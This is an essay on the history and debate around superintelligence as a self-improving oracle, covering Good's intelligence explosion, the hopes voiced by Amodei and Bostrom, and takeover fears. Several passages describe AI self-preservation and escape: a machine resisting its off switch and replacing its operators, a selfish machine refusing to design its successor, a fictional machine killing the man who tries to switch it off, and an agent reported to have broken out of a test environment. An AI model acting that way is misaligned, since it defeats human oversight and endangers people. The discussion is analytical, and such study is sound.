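# Superintelligence as a self-improving oracle: the idea, the hopes and the fears

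## Where the idea came from: a machine that improves itself and can be asked anything

Superintelligence is the usual name for a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Between 1948 and 1965, three mathematicians who knew the first computers well, John von Neumann, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, sketched how such a machine might come about and what people might do with it. A clever enough machine would design a cleverer one, or rebuild itself, and each gain would make the next one easier, until the resulting machine could answer nearly any question. Some readers hope such a machine would end disease and poverty, while others fear it would end the human race. Others have drawn from the idea a plan for building the useful part of the machine without the dangerous part, or think the idea rests on a confusion about what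 intelligence is.

The picture combines three ideas. The first is a *threshold*, a level of ability beyond which a machine's self-improvement sustains itself. The second is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The third is the *oracle*, a superintelligence seen as something people consult for answers to any question, whatever else it may do. These ideas usually appear together, but they don't have to. A machine could answer almost any question without having helped design itself, or rebuild itself for years without anyone asking it a question. The ideas also have separate origins, and the threshold came first.

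### A critical size for machines and minds

Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did much to establish the design of the modern computer, spent part of his last decade on a general theory of automata, a word he used for both organisms and machines. He spoke about a threshold at a symposium in 1948, and at greater length in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

Von Neumann began with a puzzle about machines and living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. An automaton that builds another automaton needs a complete description of it, plus rules for building it, so it seems that machines can only build things less complicated than themselves. Yet organisms copy themselves, and over the course of evolution simple ones have had far more elaborate descendants. By "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", or how difficult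 and involved a thing's operations can be, rather than how intricate it looks.

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann argued that what an automaton can build depends on its size. Below some minimum number of parts, it can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that minimum, construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. The ENIAC, then the largest computer, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

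He had a construction to support at least part of this. In it, a dozen or so kinds of simple part float in unlimited supply in a large container: girders, switching elements like nerve cells, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that joins two pieces. One automaton, A, builds whatever machine a coded description specifies. A second, B, copies descriptions. A control unit, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the combination of A, B and C is given a description of itself, it builds another A, B and C with the same description inside, and that one does the same. This avoids an infinite regress because the machine only has to copy its description, which doesn't require a further description of the description. A random change in the part of the description that specifies some by-product works like a mutation, and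 the offspring can still reproduce.

This proves less than the word "explosive" suggests. A can build something larger and more complicated than itself, but only if it receives a proportionally larger description, as von Neumann acknowledged. Nothing in his scheme writes a better description. In nature, mutation and selection do that, blindly and over hundreds of millions of years. Nor was he talking about intelligence. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes his aim as machines that could reproduce, carry out other arbitrary tasks, and evolve towards harder ones. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), judged that the 1949 lectures "came very close" to the later idea of an explosion of intelligence. The lectures do describe decline below a critical size and runaway growth above it, but they don't include a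 machine that works out for itself what the next machine should be. Von Neumann also warned his audience that the whole matter would remain vague until somebody defined complication correctly. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch went a little further in 1952, remarking that a self-reproducing machine able to learn could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

Turing applied the idea of a threshold to thought. He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, who had written about Charles Babbage's unbuilt mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. She held that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) granted that one might say a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A small atomic pile, as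 people then called a nuclear reactor, behaves in the same way, because a neutron that enters it causes a disturbance that dies away. But if the pile is big enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical, so that a single idea may produce a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He considered animal minds very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

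Later arguments about self-improvement rely on something like the arithmetic behind this comparison. Suppose each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas. One idea then leads to *k*, those lead to *k*², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Two nearly identical minds can therefore differ enormously in output if one is just below the threshold and the other just above it. This is why people who believe in a threshold expect so much from a small further step.

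Turing did not press the idea. He had no way to measure *k* for a person or a machine, and he called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than an argument. The idea also falls short of self-improvement, because a supercritical mind, as he describes it, produces theories without becoming a better mind. Newton's ideas led to other ideas for decades but left Newton about as clever as before. A threshold of self-improvement would require the ideas to raise the ability that produced them. Turing did expect machines to overtake people. In 1951, as lukeprog records, he said that once they started, it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers".

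### The machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, first combined these ideas in a review of a textbook on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree had an open mind on the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, agreed that the question was exciting, because a machine so nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, "could become a modern oracle". He thought machines would probably cross the threshold from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior when they "could do their own programming". He added that such speculations would not suit the book's matter-of-fact style.

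Good gave the argument itself in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is about brains and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The part people now remember fills half of the last page. Good argued that once people had designed one good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and nobody would need to work.

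Like von Neumann, Good spoke of a "critical size". He thought a mechanical brain was unlikely to be really useful until it came near that size, so the time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This early advice about the speed of AI progress is sensible if usefulness comes late and all at once, but that premise was a guess, and Good offered no support for it.

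In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short 1962 piece for an anthology of scientific speculation that he edited with two colleagues, Good proposed reaching the first highly intelligent machine in stages. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce the equal of the baby Newton, or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which Good explained in a note meant development far faster than science had ever seen.

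The argument depends most on the step from the ordinary baby to Newton. If a genius machine costs only a little more to build than one of average human intelligence, there is little reason to stop at the average one. Good (1965) used this point in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If a machine of ordinary ability could be built at all, Good thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would buy one far beyond any human being.

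Good knew of a reason to doubt this. In a 1962 note he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large. That would explain why genius goes with madness and why people are not cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations: adults often maltreat both geniuses and madmen when they are young, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. These are reasonable explanations for people, but they hardly bear on whether very large artificial minds would have the same problems of organisation.

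The paper of 1965 contains the version that nearly everyone quotes. Good's name for the machine is "ultraintelligent", an older and slightly stricter word than superintelligent, since it requires the machine to win at every intellectual activity and not merely at nearly all of them. His argument takes only a few lines, and it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
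2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, Good's name for the rapid growth in ability that he expected past the threshold, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

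The first three lines are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition. They don't specify what the new machines are "better" than. But if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it far surpasses them at design, then it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself, giving one round of improvement.

An explosion needs many rounds of improvement, and the definition does not guarantee that the gains stay large. If each machine manages only half the gain of the one before it, the gains run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their total never reaches twice the first. The machines would still surpass human intelligence, though perhaps not by much. Whether the gains shrink like this or lead to an explosion depends on the *returns to research*, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces, after allowing for research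 getting harder. Good writes "unquestionably" where he needs a premise about returns, which later economists and philosophers have tried to supply in formal terms. He also moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen without accounting for the money and time needed to build the new machines.

Good worried more that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, as he wrote in 1962. By 1965 he was attributing the point to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses the job because it does not want to be out of work. Both times he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment, until it has changed "out of all recognition". This removes the machine's reason to refuse, because it no longer has anything to lose, but it is an odd policy to give much more power to a machine that puts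 its own interests before its instructions. Good treated selfishness as an obstacle to the intelligence explosion and did not ask, at this point, whether it might be a reason to avoid one.

That fits poorly with the condition in the fifth line. A writer for Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the paper almost always leave out both the docility condition and the opening sentence, which makes human survival depend on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. For example, the entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, ends the quotation at "need ever make". So does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is more surprising because MIRI is best known for its concern that nobody will be able to control such a machine.

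Without the condition, the passage reads as a plain forecast of plenty, but the forecast depends on that condition, which Good left undeveloped. He required that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", not that people know how to control it before they switched it on. People would therefore have to ask the oracle how to control it, and rely on its answer when they had no independent means of control. Later writers call a machine *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept, and a misaligned machine's advice on how to control it would be worthless. According to lukeprog, Good returned to the idea in 1982, when he suggested that since philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, one might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of designing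 an ethical one.

One economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was by definition worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He proposed to value it at a megakeynes, a million times Keynes's value, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the next sentence he mentioned the opposite possibility, that the human race would become redundant, but he never said how likely he thought it was. He gave little other support for his opening claim about survival, and he later changed his mind about it.

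### "Futuristic oracles"

Good's fullest account of what the machines would be for is in his 1962 piece, where he calls them "futuristic oracles". People would let them tackle all the most difficult problems of science. Medicine and methods of finding information would leap ahead from one month to the next, and professional scientists "might have to take a back seat". If properly "motivated", the machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions. They would need to do so to make up for problems they had caused themselves, such as overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once robots did the work. Good wrote that if the suggestions were sensible and came out of sufficiently impressive boxes, the world would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*.

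People consult the oracles in this account, but the oracles also design robots. These robots take orders from people, though their "brains" would probably sit inside the oracles and communicate with the robot bodies continuously. Somebody who tells such a robot to dig a ditch is therefore telling the oracle to dig it.

Good's remarks on government show the same mixture. He wanted there eventually to be only one oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he saw no need to worry. The machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this "a possible route to world government" and added the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" The passage is playful and shouldn't be read as a constitutional proposal,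 but within a few lines it has the United Nations controlling the oracle and the oracles settling the most important political question of the age between themselves.

Good's oracle is therefore much broader than the word now tends to suggest. Later writers on AI safety narrowed "oracle" to mean a system built to do nothing except answer questions, in the hope that it would be safer. In this report, the narrow kind is called an *answer-only system*. It is still an oracle, but most oracles of Good's sort also design things, run things and negotiate. In today's vocabulary they are also *agents*, systems that pursue goals by taking actions in the world over many steps. The difference matters when someone cites the oracle's benefits, because an answer-only system could provide some of them, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a piece of political advice, but not others, such as a workforce of robots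 with their brains in the main machine.

Good acknowledged that machines might turn out to have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that they did not. If they did, people would have to be content with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages, and writing uninspired music and poetry. The hope of an explosion in science and the arts would then rest on specially bred men and women. An editor of the anthology added a different doubt in square brackets at the end. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway, and human scientists might sometimes have the advantage because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection does not depend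 on it.

Good guessed that the oracles would arrive in 1978. In his lecture of December 1958, he had estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a central date of 1978 and a range from about 1972 to 1988. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, which ended without one.

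Science fiction had imagined the oracle before Good did, as both a hope and a threat. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine that will combine all the knowledge of all the galaxies. One of them asks the first question, which no single machine has been able to answer: is there a God? "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. The man who threw the switch leaps to turn it off, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. The engineers had only wanted a machine that could answer their questions. It became dangerous because they connected every computer into one, a step Good would later recommend as a way to avoid conflict, although by 1970 he too was warning that an off switch might not be enough.

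Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) starts from a similar idea. Two technicians ask a giant computer whether anyone can reverse entropy, the slow running down of the universe, and it replies that it does not have enough data. Over the following ages, people ask the computer's successors the same question and get the same reply. Humans eventually stop building these successors. Each machine instead designs the next and passes on everything it has learned, without the reluctance that worried Good. The final machine finds the answer long after the stars and human minds are gone. Nobody is left to hear it, so the machine demonstrates the answer by creating light.

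In an afterword to *Answer*, the editor Jim Baen recalled that when he came to Brown's story after Asimov's, he first thought it was the same story, then decided it was a completely different one that happened to have the same plot. People build the greatest possible machine, ask it the greatest possible question, and it becomes something like God. This is a catastrophe in Brown's version, while in Asimov's it is the machine's last act of faithful service. Both machines do more than answer questions. Brown's kills a man to protect its power supply, and even Asimov's friendly one makes a universe.

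In his lecture for IBM, Good wrote that the intelligence explosion could end in Utopia or in human extinction, and that the outcome "will depend on how the problem is handled by the machines." In the next sentence, he said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how.

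## The hopeful reading: science, medicine and plenty from one invention

The hope that Good's machine will bring Utopia rests on three premises. The first is that most of what makes human lives short or wretched comes from unsolved problems, such as how to stop a tumour spreading or make clean energy cheap. The second is that enough intelligence can solve these problems, and the third is that people can manufacture intelligence. If all three are true, whoever builds the machine is working on every other problem at the same time, and it is hard to think of a better use for the money.

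The last premise looked like the weakest in 1965 but now looks like the strongest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. The first premise is shakier. War differs from an unsolved problem like cancer because the two sides want conflicting outcomes, and many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. How much this matters depends on whether one hopes the machine will save humanity from some other disaster, make people healthy and rich, or tell them how to live.

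### Rescue

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He did not name the danger there. He added that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", referring to the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage when the characters had no other way out of the plot. He presumably thought that humanity, too, could not escape its troubles without help.

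In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that lukeprog reprints, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that we should rush towards intelligent machines even though they threaten our existence. He granted that even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he also thought that sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth, the sun will expand, invaders will arrive from the stars, or a black hole will swallow the galaxy. He reasoned that a bigger and more competent culture copes better with such disasters, and that the larger ones come less often, so a culture that grows rapidly enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

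The mathematics of this is sound. If a culture has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in each century, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries and no chance of lasting for ever. But if growth halves the danger every century, the risks of 1, ½, ¼ per cent and so on add up to only 2 per cent, and the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The danger has to shrink fast enough. If it falls as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ per cent and so on, the sum grows without limit and something eventually destroys the culture.

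The mathematics doesn't support rushing. The sun will take billions of years to expand, which is a reason to build the machine eventually and without hurry. Growth must also add no dangers of its own, and Moravec had just said that intelligent machines are dangerous. He promises survival only to a culture, which could be made up entirely of machines and still fit the mathematics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a better reason for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects the risk from powerful technologies other than AI to rise, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could advise on world-scale decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. An oracle could do much of this. But he also warns that AI just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start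 a war. If so, people would need superintelligence partly to protect them from dangers created by earlier AI.

### Abundance

Most hopeful writers care more about plenty than about rescue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the term "the singularity" for the time when machine intelligence overtakes ours and progress becomes impossible to predict. In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

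The most careful estimate of how people would benefit from superintelligence is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in five to ten years. He doesn't think it would transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output when other inputs are scarce. More pilots, for example, add little to an air force with no spare planes. Amodei wants to ask the same question about intelligence in each field.

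His answer for biology is that it adds a great deal. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks enough talent could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, for these reasons:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
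- Many could have come years earlier. CRISPR, a bacterial immune defence, had been known since the 1980s, but 25 years passed before anyone saw that it could edit genes generally.
- Successful projects are often small and unpromising at first, so money can't be the main ingredient.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers can pursue them at once.

At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but he doubts that 100 years' worth could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists among his predictions the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei also predicts cures or prevention for most mental illness.

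This argument is much better than extrapolating a curve, but all its evidence comes from discoveries that people have already made. Amodei's list can't include discoveries that depend on data nobody has collected, so it may overstate how much cleverness matters. The same researchers may also keep succeeding because their first success brought them money, students and good equipment. Even CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but did not show by experiment that they were part of an immune defence until 2007. An oracle asked in 1990 what the repeats were for would have had to guess from very little evidence. Amodei's tenfold increase is possible, but his examples don't establish it.

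The hopeful reading also needs a system that does more than answer questions. Amodei insists that he means a "virtual biologist", not a tool for analysing data. It would design and run experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. A system that only answers questions could still tell people what to do, but the experiments would run at human speed.

Amodei is less confident about everything outside the laboratory. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He is "hopeful, though not confident" that AI can bring the growth needed to close much of the gap, because corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse treatments stand in the way. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is easily used for propaganda and surveillance. His confidence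 therefore falls where the first premise of the hopeful argument weakens. He expects ills that are unsolved problems to disappear, but he expects a struggle over those that arise from conflict.

He has not withdrawn any of this, but his emphasis has shifted. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) describes as a warning about imminent risks in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. By the time of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought the country of geniuses was likely if progress continued for just another year or two. He still expected AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, but he worried that drug regulators, who typically spend seven or eight years on a new drug, could not keep up with the number of new ones.

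Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, took a more cheerful view in "The Gentle Singularity", a short essay published in June 2025. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a critical commentary, quotes its opening: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains that his forecast rests on several feedback loops running at once. AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Altman expected people to take each new ability for granted soon after it arrived, so the change would feel gradual.

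The critical commentary objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it plainly won't be. A narrower objection is that a loop in which better AI produces better AI faster gives no reason to expect gentleness, and that people can quickly get used to something that isn't safe.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying in an interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". Shortly before, an agent built on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, whereas Altman's begins while daily life still looks normal, so people can treat any new ability as a further sign of it. This makes Altman's version very hard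 to refute, and of little help in judging whether the plenty is coming.

### Wisdom

In 1982, Good suggested an ambitious use for the oracle. People might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, an approach he said "cannot be ruled out" in a passage that lukeprog quotes. If philosophers have failed because the problems are too hard for human minds, it seems sensible to get a better mind. Bostrom partly agrees in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that a superintelligence could easily do ethics better than we do, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking.

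Good thinking isn't enough, though. Suppose the machine answers that people ought to hand all government over to it. It might be right, it might be mistaken, or it might know what morality requires and want something else. To rule out the last possibility, people must already know that the machine aims to tell them the truth, but its aims were what they hoped to get from its answer. Bostrom leaves an important part of the matter to the machine's designers.

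This is circular, but the problem can be reduced. People can trust an honest accountant without sharing his religion, and they could likewise trust a machine that gives true answers and doesn't try to steer them, even if it lacks the correct theory of justice. That is surely less to ask for than all of ethics, though it may still be hard.

If people could check the machine's answers, they would not need to trust it. Mathematicians can check each line of a proof, whoever wrote it. People can also check the steps of a moral argument, but they accept its premises because they seem right. A machine far better than us at arguing could probably make a false premise seem right, and no experiment would expose the error. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has said that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided to consider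 the question for itself. He may overrate the morality of 1700, though we at least know what is wrong with it.

Good's plan faces a further difficulty if moral questions have no answers apart from what somebody values. The machine would then have to start from somebody's values, and whose values to use is one of the questions people wanted to ask it. So the plan can work only for someone who already has an honest machine and is willing to run an ultraintelligent machine of unknown morals while it works out the answers.

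### Nothing left to do

Even if the machine were honest, the diseases were gone and everyone were rich, there would be a serious objection: a machine that answers every question and does every task would leave people with nothing they were needed for. In the piece that follows Good's in the 1962 anthology, the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge joked that being unemployed is a harder job than most and ought to be paid accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he added, people would willingly give up half of it to have a job.

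Amodei finds this question harder than his others because it is vaguer. He replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He spends plenty of time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, and doesn't care that someone somewhere is much better at them. Hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives meaningless without hunting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says that the need for purpose is ultimately more important than the need for income, and that policy can only give society time to work out an answer.

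This deals with the swimmer but not with the cancer researcher. She doesn't mind other people being better at research while there is still work left to do, but she would mind if somebody finished it all.

Bostrom takes the objection further than most of its supporters do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he distinguishes the loss of jobs, which he calls shallow redundancy, from deep redundancy, in which leisure activities lose their point too. A drug could keep people fit without exercise, a machine might one day put knowledge straight into their brains without study, and a robot might bring up their children better than they would. In what he calls a "solved world", almost nothing that people do for its results would still need doing.

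His replies amount to a list of goods that would remain:

- Pleasure, which technology could provide without the boredom that now goes with idleness.
- Experiences worth having for what they are of, such as an understanding of something true or beautiful.
- Activities that people do for their own sake.
- Artificial purposes, like those of games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there would be no help.
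- Purposes that come from other people and from tradition. If a friend wants you to come to her wedding, a better guest won't do.

I think most readers will agree that the last of these is the strongest, because the need is real and no machine, however clever, can meet it.

Artificial purposes are weaker because a person who invents a goal knows they can drop it without consequence, whereas a doctor can't decide that the patient no longer matters. Bostrom accepts that a solved world would have less of the purpose that comes from real needs, but he thinks the other goods could outweigh the loss. That seems right for anyone now struggling to get enough to eat.

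### How much risk is it worth?

If the benefits are this large, people might reasonably accept some danger to get them, and Bostrom has tried to calculate how much. He thinks humanity is more like a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill him than like someone playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the machine has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If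 the machine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Each year of waiting costs the lives of those who die in it, and buys a reduction in the risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises expected years of life, depending on the risk at the start and on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

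| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety work is slow but not hopeless. The table does not show how much danger remains at the end of the wait. If a machine has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the chance is still about 19 per cent after the recommended 9.4 years.

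These results depend heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3 per cent, a rate Bostrom calls medium, the highest risk at which his formula favours launching at once over never launching falls from 97 per cent to about 44. At the same discount rate, with a 50 per cent risk and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years, but it returns to zero if life after the launch is made twice as good. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but that is true only if safety work goes reasonably fast.

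His more elaborate models favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most about safety once they had the real system to study, and they could time the launch according to its test results. He warns that a badly run pause might drive the work underground or into the military. The old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours a shorter pause.

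The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position of both Bostrom and Amodei accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's view of how fast to develop the machine better than his view of how fast to deploy it. A more specific objection is that whoever launches the machine chooses for everybody, unlike a patient who chooses an operation for himself. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would pass his simplest test, because the survivors would live so long.

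Bostrom does not offer the calculation as a policy. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his describes the paper's moral stance, which counts only people alive now, as one he would not endorse all things considered. He showed in 2003 that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. The comparison with surgery leaves those generations out, because a patient's death in surgery does not usually end his family line, whereas human extinction would end every family line.

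## The fearful reading: a machine that pursues its own ends

Bostrom's calculation takes the chance that the machine kills everyone as a given. An obedient machine could do great harm on its owner's behalf, but in its purest form the fear is that the machine would cause a disaster nobody intends. It would destroy people in the course of doing something else, as a farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs without having anything against them. Saying that such a machine "wants" something means only that it chooses actions it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

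### From the off switch to the machine's motives

Turing raised the worry on BBC radio in May 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him saying that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. This worry is about human pride, and it assumes that people could still turn the machines off. In another talk that year, quoted by lukeprog, Turing went further and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", though he didn't explain what they would do with it.

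In the same broadcast, Turing again answered Lovelace. He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that he saw no need to assume that people know the consequences of their orders. A week earlier, his colleague Max Newman had told listeners that even a program of moderate length can lead to calculations its own author can't predict. So a machine can do something terrible while following its orders. This had already happened in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), where machines ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomise the people who resist.

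Good (1970) returned to the off switch in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He called for an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Some had suggested being ready to cut the machine's power. Good replied, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, that this is "not as simple as that", because the machine could recommend who its operators should be and later replace them with robots. The machine's opponents would be ridiculed at first and imprisoned if necessary. In this scenario, people follow the advice they built the machine to give until they can no longer refuse it.

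Good did not explain why the machine would mind being off. He concluded that people must watch its "motivation", as they should with politicians. But politicians already have ambition and vanity, and he gave no reason to expect either in a machine.

He did ask how bad the outcome would be. If the machines were not conscious, human extinction would leave a "zombie world" that went on in complex ways with nobody there to be interested. He valued this at zero, and thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people lived in misery. But the alternative to extinction need not be one of those societies.

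In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had understood runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as their "tool" than rabbits or robins can use people. He thought physical extinction was possible, but perhaps not the scariest outcome, given the different ways people treat animals.

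The comparison with rabbits is incomplete because rabbits did not design us, whereas people will have at least some influence over what the machine is like. Vinge doubted that they could use this advantage well. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and that competitors would build the more dangerous kind. He also expected development to continue even if every government were terrified of the machine, because each advance in automation would be so valuable that a ban would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

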